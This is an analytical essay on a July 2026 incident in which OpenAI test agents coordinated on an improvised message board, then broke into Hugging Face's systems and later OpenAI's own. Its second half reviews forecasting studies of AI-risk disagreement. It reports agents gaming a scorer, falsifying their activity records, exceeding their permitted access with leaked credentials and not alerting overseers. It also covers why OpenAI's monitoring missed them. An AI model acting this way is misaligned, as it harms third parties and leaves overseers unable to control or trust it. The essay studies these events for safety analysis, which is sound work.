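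If people take ten weeks to notice a problem, as with the police tip, eight more weeks to investigate it properly and six months to pass a law, the whole response takes roughly ten months. That would be soon enough if loss of control came two years after the first visible sign, but not if it came after six months. In the shorter case, only steps a company can take by itself, such as shutting down its own system, would come in time.

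## The three questions applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Outside investigators later studied the agents' messages and written reasoning, so the attack provides evidence about the agents' motives and capabilities, and about how long people took to notice.

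### Five days in July

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The test, called ExploitGym, consists of 898 exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve secret text. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises. It meant to isolate them from one another, and it gave some of them enough computing time to run for days.

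The exercises' creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of them, a mistake made it impossible to retrieve the text by using the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed signs of one another in an internal service that they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in and sent over a thousand messages. METR found that by the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

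Within hours, the agents could work out the secret text for any exercise without using the weakness. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent most of the next few days trying to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed on the first night by handing in the answers they had.

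Agents took an interest in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts at the test, which could contain clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them with the group. The next day, agents got into the company's production systems. Hundreds of others stopped their other work to join them, and about 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

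Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### What the investigators could see

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they mark. In a footnote, METR adds that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their findings.

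The narrow scope is probably a bigger limitation than the redactions. The investigators studied almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards and its response were also out of scope, so most of the evidence about detection comes from the company that failed to detect the attack. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

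The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They could not read them all, so they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The investigators caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Its judgement has little effect on the dates and message counts but a large effect on the explanations of why agents acted as they did, which might make the agents look nicer or more impressive than they were.

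The investigators also needed extra time to discover how hard agents had worked to falsify the records of their own actions. They and OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, but Cotra writes that the team learned this only on its second-to-last day.

### Motives: a test score, and helping other agents

At least for most of the agents, the investigation contradicts both the early reports of an attempt to steal answers and Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at the peak of recruitment.

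| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

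Most agents had several reasons. The main reason was the scorer for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers.

The top row is what we would expect from score-seekers. In the third row, many agents sought access without a clear plan for using it. This resembles the more general idea that power is useful for almost any goal, though the agents' goal was still to pass a test.

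Score-seeking does not explain why some agents gave up their own chances in order to help others. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that the rest of the group could learn something. Other agents recruited them and sometimes pressured them. One agent got permission for an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath", and went ahead. Another, which still had a very large budget, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

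Many of these volunteers had already seen the secret text and believed the scorer would fail them for it. They had little to lose, so the threshold formula predicts that they would be more willing to take a risk. But an agent that cared only about its own score would also have had nothing to gain, since the information would reach the others after its run had ended. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. If that is right, training for ordinary teamwork led agents to help one another cheat without making them loyal to AI as such.

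Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. These doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent summed up its reasoning as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset but asked the group first, and it dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

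No agent alerted OpenAI. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered telling a human. Some decided it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. This is evidence against the view that AI systems will report one another without being asked. Redwood had expected reports from score-seeking monitors, which can gain by reporting, but these agents had no such incentive.

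On motives, the attack best fits the prediction that training would produce serious, knowing rule-breaking in pursuit of a score. It gives little support to those who expected schemers. The agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, and they falsified records to deceive an automated scorer, but they showed only rare, weak signs of trying to deceive people. When the investigators asked, OpenAI had not finished its own search for severe deception but had found nothing notable. The attack is also consistent with LeCun's view that AI will have no desire to dominate, but it shows how much damage agents can do without one. Hardly anyone seems to have predicted the self-sacrifice, which Cotra lists among the things that surprised her.

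### Capability: what the group could do that one agent could not

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. One reason is that an agent normally stops running when it hands in its work, so it never finds out how the scorer handles it. An agent in a group could arrange for that information to reach the others after it stopped. In one attempt, about a dozen agents offered to help a volunteer, and the group learned the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

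The group also continued after individual agents stopped. When the agent that had started the message board was running low on budget, it gave its notes to a new agent that had the same exercise and far more computing time. The new agent became the chief coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to it.

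Nobody had told the agents to make rules or messaging tools, but within four days they had developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's plans. They also set up personal mailboxes and, after some agents had posted under others' names, a way of signing messages to prove who had written them.

The agents were still often clumsy. One announced a high-stakes action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. Agents confidently predicted when their machines would restart, and were wrong. In one experiment on sending oversized output, several agents that volunteered apparently crashed their own runs.

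The agents' main projects, all meant to get round a check that did not exist, also fell short. The agents built easier versions of the programs they had to attack, but the investigators never saw them get the test to use one. They learned to fake parts of the record of their activity, and about 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes, all apparently small trials. By 13 July they had not managed to erase anything already in the record. The Hugging Face attack succeeded technically but revealed little useful information about the scorer.

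The group also resisted little at the end. Some agents assumed a service that had shut them out was busy or under maintenance, and decided to wait. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so they did not begin as a rogue deployment, but the group's performance fits METR's June conclusion that agents might start a small rogue deployment but could not defend it.

The incident counts against the view that agents inclined to fake their results would be hopeless at working together. These agents shared failures as well as successes, corrected one another and apologised for false alarms. Karnofsky assumed in his 2022 argument that large numbers of AIs would cooperate against people, and this incident is an example of something like that. But about 95% of the agents ran on a single model, so it provides little evidence about whether systems from different companies would cooperate. So far, the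 evidence also supports those who expected a large gap between breaking into computers and holding on to power, and it counts against Amodei's forecast, drawn from this attack, of a swarm that could seize the internet.

### Detection: several alarms and little understanding

The message board of 8 July followed an earlier one, which began in May when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in the same internal service. OpenAI's staff came across parts of the problem several times before they understood it.

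| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool gave an alert, and staff traced it to test agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service | It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
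| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It shut the agents out, then announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | It began an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

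Hugging Face did fairly well. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI took about nine days after the break-in to connect it with its own agents, or 23 days counting from the June alert, which had already led staff to a message board.

Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, blame OpenAI for failing repeatedly over two months even though everything happened on the company's own computers in something close to English. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise, when it made its repairs in early July, that there was a message board or why it mattered. The people on call in June had known about one, so part of the failure was that this information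 did not reach those leaders.

The July messages show how badly it can mislead to treat the chances of detecting each message as independent. Suppose OpenAI had a one in 10,000 chance of noticing each of the 70,000 messages and files. If those chances were independent, the probability of OpenAI noticing none of them would be less than one in 1,000. Yet OpenAI did not discover the July board until the alert on 19 July. The messages all passed through a channel that nobody was watching for conversation, so sending more of them hardly increased the risk of discovery.

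During the test, OpenAI was not using the system that reviews risky actions in its coding product. After the incident, it ran that system on some of the agents' records. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI had also switched off some other safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

### The second intrusion, on 19 July

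The alert that started OpenAI's investigation was not directly related to Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents in a test broke out of their restricted environment and moved through connected parts of OpenAI's research systems. The same day, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access and then took full control of one group of machines in OpenAI's cloud. They also got access to other internal services and made changes that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's infrastructure to the internet.

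OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The company reports no effect on customer data. In a later account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said that five agents had built on others' work to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. That again suggests the agents were interested in scores, but nobody outside OpenAI has examined this intrusion the way METR examined the first.

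*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) calls this episode even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face, and there is a good case for that. Cotra's route to takeover begins inside an AI company and requires each new model to join the agents that came before it. Here, a different model found the tools where they had been left and continued from where the earlier agents had stopped, without needing to be recruited or even contacted.

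The intrusion also gave the agents away. Without it, the link to Hugging Face might have taken longer to find, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and might have worked out the link themselves.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had shut down nearly all work with that family of internal models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind the attack, and of models derived from it. This supports the view that a company would switch off a dangerous system. People at two companies also noticed a great deal, so the prediction that nobody would notice anything was wrong. But the pessimists were right that noticing is not enough, and these agents had made little effort to hide from people.

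### Halfway to takeover, or an industrial accident

Cotra's impression that the incident was more than halfway to a takeover rests partly on how wrong her expectations had been. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, perhaps reading one another's files by chance, but she found hundreds working in organised teams. This surprised her even though she was already worried about takeover. The tagline on the Dwarkesh Podcast page for her interview is that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

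Clark (2026) reacted similarly, writing in *Import AI 471* that the agents' communication and selflessness made him much more worried that humans could lose a conflict with machines. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, but his argument does not depend on whose agents they were. A group whose members will accept losses for one another is harder to stop than the same number of agents acting alone.

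Whether the attack was halfway to an AI takeover depends on how hard the remaining steps are. The agents showed that they could break in, cooperate and ignore rules they understood, but not that they had an aim that would outlast the test, could survive a determined search, or had any means of gaining hard power. Cotra expects AI to improve fast enough to make the remaining steps much easier. Someone who thinks those steps are the difficult part could accept every fact in her report and put the incident at 5% of the way.

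OpenAI's report comes closest to treating the attack as an industrial accident, in which several ordinary faults coincided. It describes an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the explanations. The figures partly support this. There were 198 exercises, 22% of the 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

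That is a large improvement, but OpenAI runs very many agents. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, there would still be a 95% chance of at least one board among 30,000 agents. Once a board exists, the odds for a single agent hardly matter, because others join in. More than 90% of the agents active on the July board when the attack took off joined the attack. Agents had also set up another board five hours before the main one, and Cotra mentions several more, so the scenario was not much of an outlier under those conditions.

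OpenAI also found evidence of a cause inside the model. Cheating and attempts to access forbidden infrastructure became more common during the training that led to the internal model, and this training sometimes rewarded them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considers the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, still thinks OpenAI is wrong to see the problem as mostly prosaic. The attack's start can fairly be called an accident, but that is no reason to expect the next attack to be smaller, since a takeover could also begin with several ordinary faults happening together.

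Some of the disagreement is about language. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as human, makes good headlines and hides important issues. Patel's account is easy to criticise on these grounds because it describes AI civilisations and compares two coordinating agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Human terms can imply more than the evidence shows. "Brotherhood" suggests a lasting bond, but the evidence is that agents helped one another for a few days, after OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. Human terms can also draw attention away from the people who set the impossible exercises and then resumed testing on 7 July.

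We can test how much depends on the human terms by describing the same events without them. Instead of saying that an agent sacrificed itself, we can say that it received a request, wrote that the result would help other agents, and took an action that probably ended its run. This description leaves out the feelings but still includes the behaviour that worries Clark, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems is the same either way. Moody does not dismiss the danger, and he counts this attack as one of three major incidents in his article.

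Steckler doubts that such incidents foreshadow a military takeover. He also thinks claiming they do could backfire, because national security officials who dismiss dramatic takeover stories may stop listening to warnings about misalignment too. He would rather campaigners focus on poorly controlled AI in military settings, which he considers a large and immediate threat.

He is right that we learn almost nothing about armies from the attack, because no agent tried to gain hard power. Someone who doubts takeover because they think agents would fail at that last step has little reason to change their estimate. The attack should matter much more to someone who was relying on agents to follow their instructions, or on an AI company to know what its own agents were doing.

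*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) places the attack in a series that began when agents first got loose inside OpenAI in May. A series is better evidence than a single case, but these incidents are not independent. Two of Moody's three incidents involved OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face and used an old German-language wiki as a message board. The third was UK AISI's test of Mythos 5. All three became public within a few months. They could be the start of a trend, or the result of one summer in which companies gave very persistent agents hard tasks and watched them too little.

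## Choosing observations that would change someone's mind

Later events will help show whether the incidents of summer 2026 began a trend. But those events can settle an argument only if the people in it say beforehand what they would count as evidence. Otherwise, each person can interpret another incident, or a year without one, as consistent with the view they already hold.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to get such statements from people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

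### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The institute had tried something similar in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Critics suggested that the superforecasters had not spent long enough on the case for AI risk, or had not met anyone who could explain it well.

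For the 2023 project the institute therefore recruited fewer people and asked more of them. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The participants argued on a forum and in moderated video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views.

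The participants were forecasting existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because they had come to think such takeovers were more likely.

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the public and political response to AI risk that spring. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap, because by the end each group could list the other's main arguments much as that group did.

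### Measuring how much an answer would matter

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible questions, most of which would have answers by 2030, and chose 37 to forecast. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

Such forecasts have to obey a rule. If U is an existential catastrophe and C is a yes answer, then

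P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C).

A person's present forecast must equal the weighted average of the forecasts they expect to hold once they know the answer. If they expected to be more worried on average after hearing it, they would already have a reason to be more worried today. The researchers used this rule to calculate each person's forecast for a "no" answer from the other three numbers.

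The rule also limits the probability a sceptic can give to a large increase in their forecast. P(C) × P(U | C) cannot exceed P(U), so someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give a probability of at most 10% to any event that would raise it to 1%. So a sceptic who says that only something very unlikely would change their mind may be reasoning consistently.

The study's first measure, value of information, is how far a person expects an answer to move their own forecast. It compares a new forecast p with an old forecast q by using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

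K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as p moves away from q. The value of information is its average over the two answers:

VOI = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × K(P(U | not C), P(U)).

In the study's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a yes at 35%. A yes would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the two divergences are 0.0080 and 0.0027, and their weighted average is 0.0045. This number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by 0.217, the score for an infallible oracle that tells her whether the catastrophe will happen. The question therefore scores about 2% of the maximum.

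The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer two people expect to be once they both know the answer. To measure how far apart forecasts a and b are, the researchers add the divergences in both directions:

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a).

If w is the chance of a yes, then

VOD = D now − [w × D after yes + (1 − w) × D after no].

The two people usually disagree about the chance of a yes, so the researchers calculate w from the geometric mean of their odds. The two people should expect to disagree less if the result is positive and more if it is negative.

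### Blake, Yael and the evaluator's question

The question that did best on the second measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. These are the forecasts of two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

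| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Both sets of forecasts are consistent with the rule. For Yael, 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%. For Blake, 0.15 × 0.22% + 0.85 × 0.196% = 0.20%.

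Combining their odds gives a 22.2% chance of a yes. On the logarithmic measure their disagreement is 0.493 now, and it would be 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The weighted average is 0.466, about 5% less than now. In percentage points the expected gap shrinks by about one, from 22.7 to 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 1.2 points, because they apply the logarithmic percentage to the original gap.)

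A yes would increase the disagreement between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The question reduces their disagreement on average only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

The expected gap also depends on whose probabilities we use. It stays at 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Blake expects that the warning sign won't appear and that Yael will become less worried, while Yael expects no change in the gap on average. For any question, if two people agree on how likely each answer is, they cannot expect the answer to bring them closer on average. A test question is therefore useful only if they assign different probabilities to its answers.

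### What would move each group

The METR question, counting its two slightly different wordings together, was the best in the set for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs. Apart from the METR question, the two groups wanted to know different things.

| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no |
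|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Will top superforecasters be at least 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Will an AI swing a democratic election without a person telling it to? | Sceptics | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
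| Will two major powers be officially at war for a year? | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Will most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% |

Each number is a separate median, so the rows need not obey the rule exactly.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If experts they trusted became less worried, participants would probably infer that good evidence had appeared rather than simply copy them. But the median sceptic would not move at all if the alignment researchers did, so that question would be expected to widen the gap by about 10% for the median pair. Questions of this kind also leave somebody else to judge the evidence.

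Six questions, including some on popular topics, had no value for the median person in either group. Two of these were whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing before release. Participants disagreed much more about explosive growth, meaning a rise of over 15% in world output in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. But even if they settled that disagreement, they might still not know what explosive growth implied about catastrophe, because ten of the 22 participants thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought lower, and four saw no effect.

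Several things may explain why no question did better. Seven years of evidence can provide only limited information about a forecast that runs to 2100, and the researchers may have missed better questions. They also did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, although a world with one such surprise would probably have others.

The forecasts were fragile, so people may be poor judges of what will change their minds. One question concerned two hypothetical AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the estimate without the disasters. Concerned participants also expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates that spring when policymakers began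 to take notice.

### The same people over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about more kinds of harm from AI over a longer period. The harms were extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
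| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's final median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Their forecast for this wider set of outcomes was less than five times as high by 2100, and 1.3 times as high over the whole thousand years. Much of the original gap therefore came from disagreement about how bad the outcome would be and how soon it would come, rather than whether AI was dangerous at all.

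The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and society to hold back some of what it had built.

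People who estimate the risk differently can still support the same policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If a 1% risk is enough to justify a precaution, whether the risk is higher than 1% is not a crux for that decision.

### Slow change and arguments with many steps

Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted predictions that need many steps to go a particular way. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been followed by the extinction of others, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned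 group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to parts of this account. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only on AI, this is not a difference in worldview and may be special pleading. Another noted that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case omitted that group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Each side thinks the outcome the other expects depends on a long chain of conditions, as Soares had argued against Carlsmith.

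A third reader thought the position required long arguments, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who predicts a break with it has to explain the mechanism. The reply was that this may explain why the arguments are long but doesn't make them any more likely to be true. Complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, on this view, and this one had failed to persuade the superforecasters, who were intelligent people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. The same reader would have drawn a different conclusion if the superforecasters had moved even to 1% or 2%.

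That is a reasonable argument for caution, but its strength depends on whether forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions are also accurate on this one. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

### The 2023 questions at the end of 2026

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but recent events are relevant to several of them. This table compares the 2023 medians with the situation in early December 2026.

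| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | Met, subject to an expert panel |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | Probably met in July 2026 |
| METR or a similar project finds the three dangerous abilities | 1% | 25% | Open, with some evidence for the first two abilities |
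| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | Open, and looking unlikely |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 17% | Open. The July attack came nowhere near this |

Solving any Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem that was still open would satisfy the mathematical question, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* by the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certifies the proof. The question also requires the key pieces to come from prompts to an AI. Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), suggests that they did.

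The sceptics had thought this result twice as likely as the concerned group did, and neither group expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group would be slightly less worried with the result than without it. Anyone who now treats the proof as strong evidence about catastrophe should explain what both groups overlooked, although the groups had spent only about ten minutes on the question.

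The question about disabling a system is more relevant. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking and getting round a developer's attempts to restrict the system. OpenAI's agents did both in July, and the company then shut down the internal model behind the attack. To count, the model must also have cost at least $10 million to develop, which seems very likely for a leading company's research model.

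The question defines power-seeking by what a system does, so the agents' behaviour fits the wording even if, as a sceptic could object, they wanted a test score and not power. If participants keep to their 2023 forecasts, the median sceptic should now be at 0.20% and the median concerned participant at 30%. That would double the sceptic's estimate but still widen the gap between the two in percentage points.

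The third ability is the difficult one for the METR question, because agents have not yet shown that they can withstand a determined attempt to shut them down. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that one criterion is much harder than the others for models that need specialised hardware, because meeting it would take a human team of engineers. Replication could therefore look easy in a plan but fail in practice.

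Of the five researchers, Christiano and Soares show no sign of having halved their estimates, based on Christiano's recent estimates and Soares's recent writing. If neither does, the answer will be yes only if the other three all halve theirs. The concerned group said in advance that a no would leave them more worried.

There seems to be no clear public case of a sceptic who named a test in advance, saw it met and updated by the promised amount. The study's participants appear under aliases, so outsiders cannot check what Blake and Yael think now. Cotra and Clark said the July attack had made them more worried, but both were worried already. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gathers new forecasts from a separate panel on several subjects, including when artificial general intelligence will arrive. People can come to expect it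 sooner without thinking catastrophe more likely, particularly if they already expected powerful AI this century.

### What a good forecasting record can support

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament, which gives a larger sample of forecasts to check. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

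More recent forecasts have the same fault. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but his own forecast was also too low. He predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

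How much the tournament's four AI results should lower our trust in the superforecasters depends on whether we treat the results as independent. If we do, we multiply the ratios of the two groups' probabilities, and the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But a single mistake, expecting slow progress on benchmarks, could explain all four. If we count them as one observation and use the average probabilities, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green technology, for example.

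Benchmarks may also exaggerate how far the world has changed. An earlier review on Open Philanthropy's site found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other signs of progress, such as computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd's revenue figures suggest that forecasters no longer overestimate economic progress at the leading companies.

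The larger problem is that takeover depends on more than how fast AI improves. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's argument in 2023 gave a low overall probability mainly because they expected people to contain the damage. Faster progress on mathematics does not refute that expectation, but it does weaken the separate sceptical argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous. A sceptic whose low estimate depends on slow progress should now raise it.

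The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so the tournament gives no reason to trust one camp's record over the other's. Humanity's survival since 2023 is also almost no evidence for either view. A 20% risk spread evenly from 2023 to 2100 is about 0.3% a year, so even the concerned group would have been about 99% sure that humanity would survive to the end of 2026.

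### Writing questions for motives, capability and detection

These results suggest how two people who disagree could write better questions. They should look for a step on which they expect different results, and write down how each answer would change their estimates. A neutral judge should be able to check the answer, because people may not change their minds if it depends on the other side's experts. The question should also resolve early enough for the answer to affect what people do.

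A test of motives should distinguish a wish for power from a wish to score well. An evaluator could give agents a chance to deceive a staff member to gain lasting access to extra computing power, in a task where that access would not improve their score. The question might be whether, by the end of 2027, any leading model takes that chance in more than 5% of runs. The setting would have to look real, and the evaluator should report how often agents suspected they were being tested.

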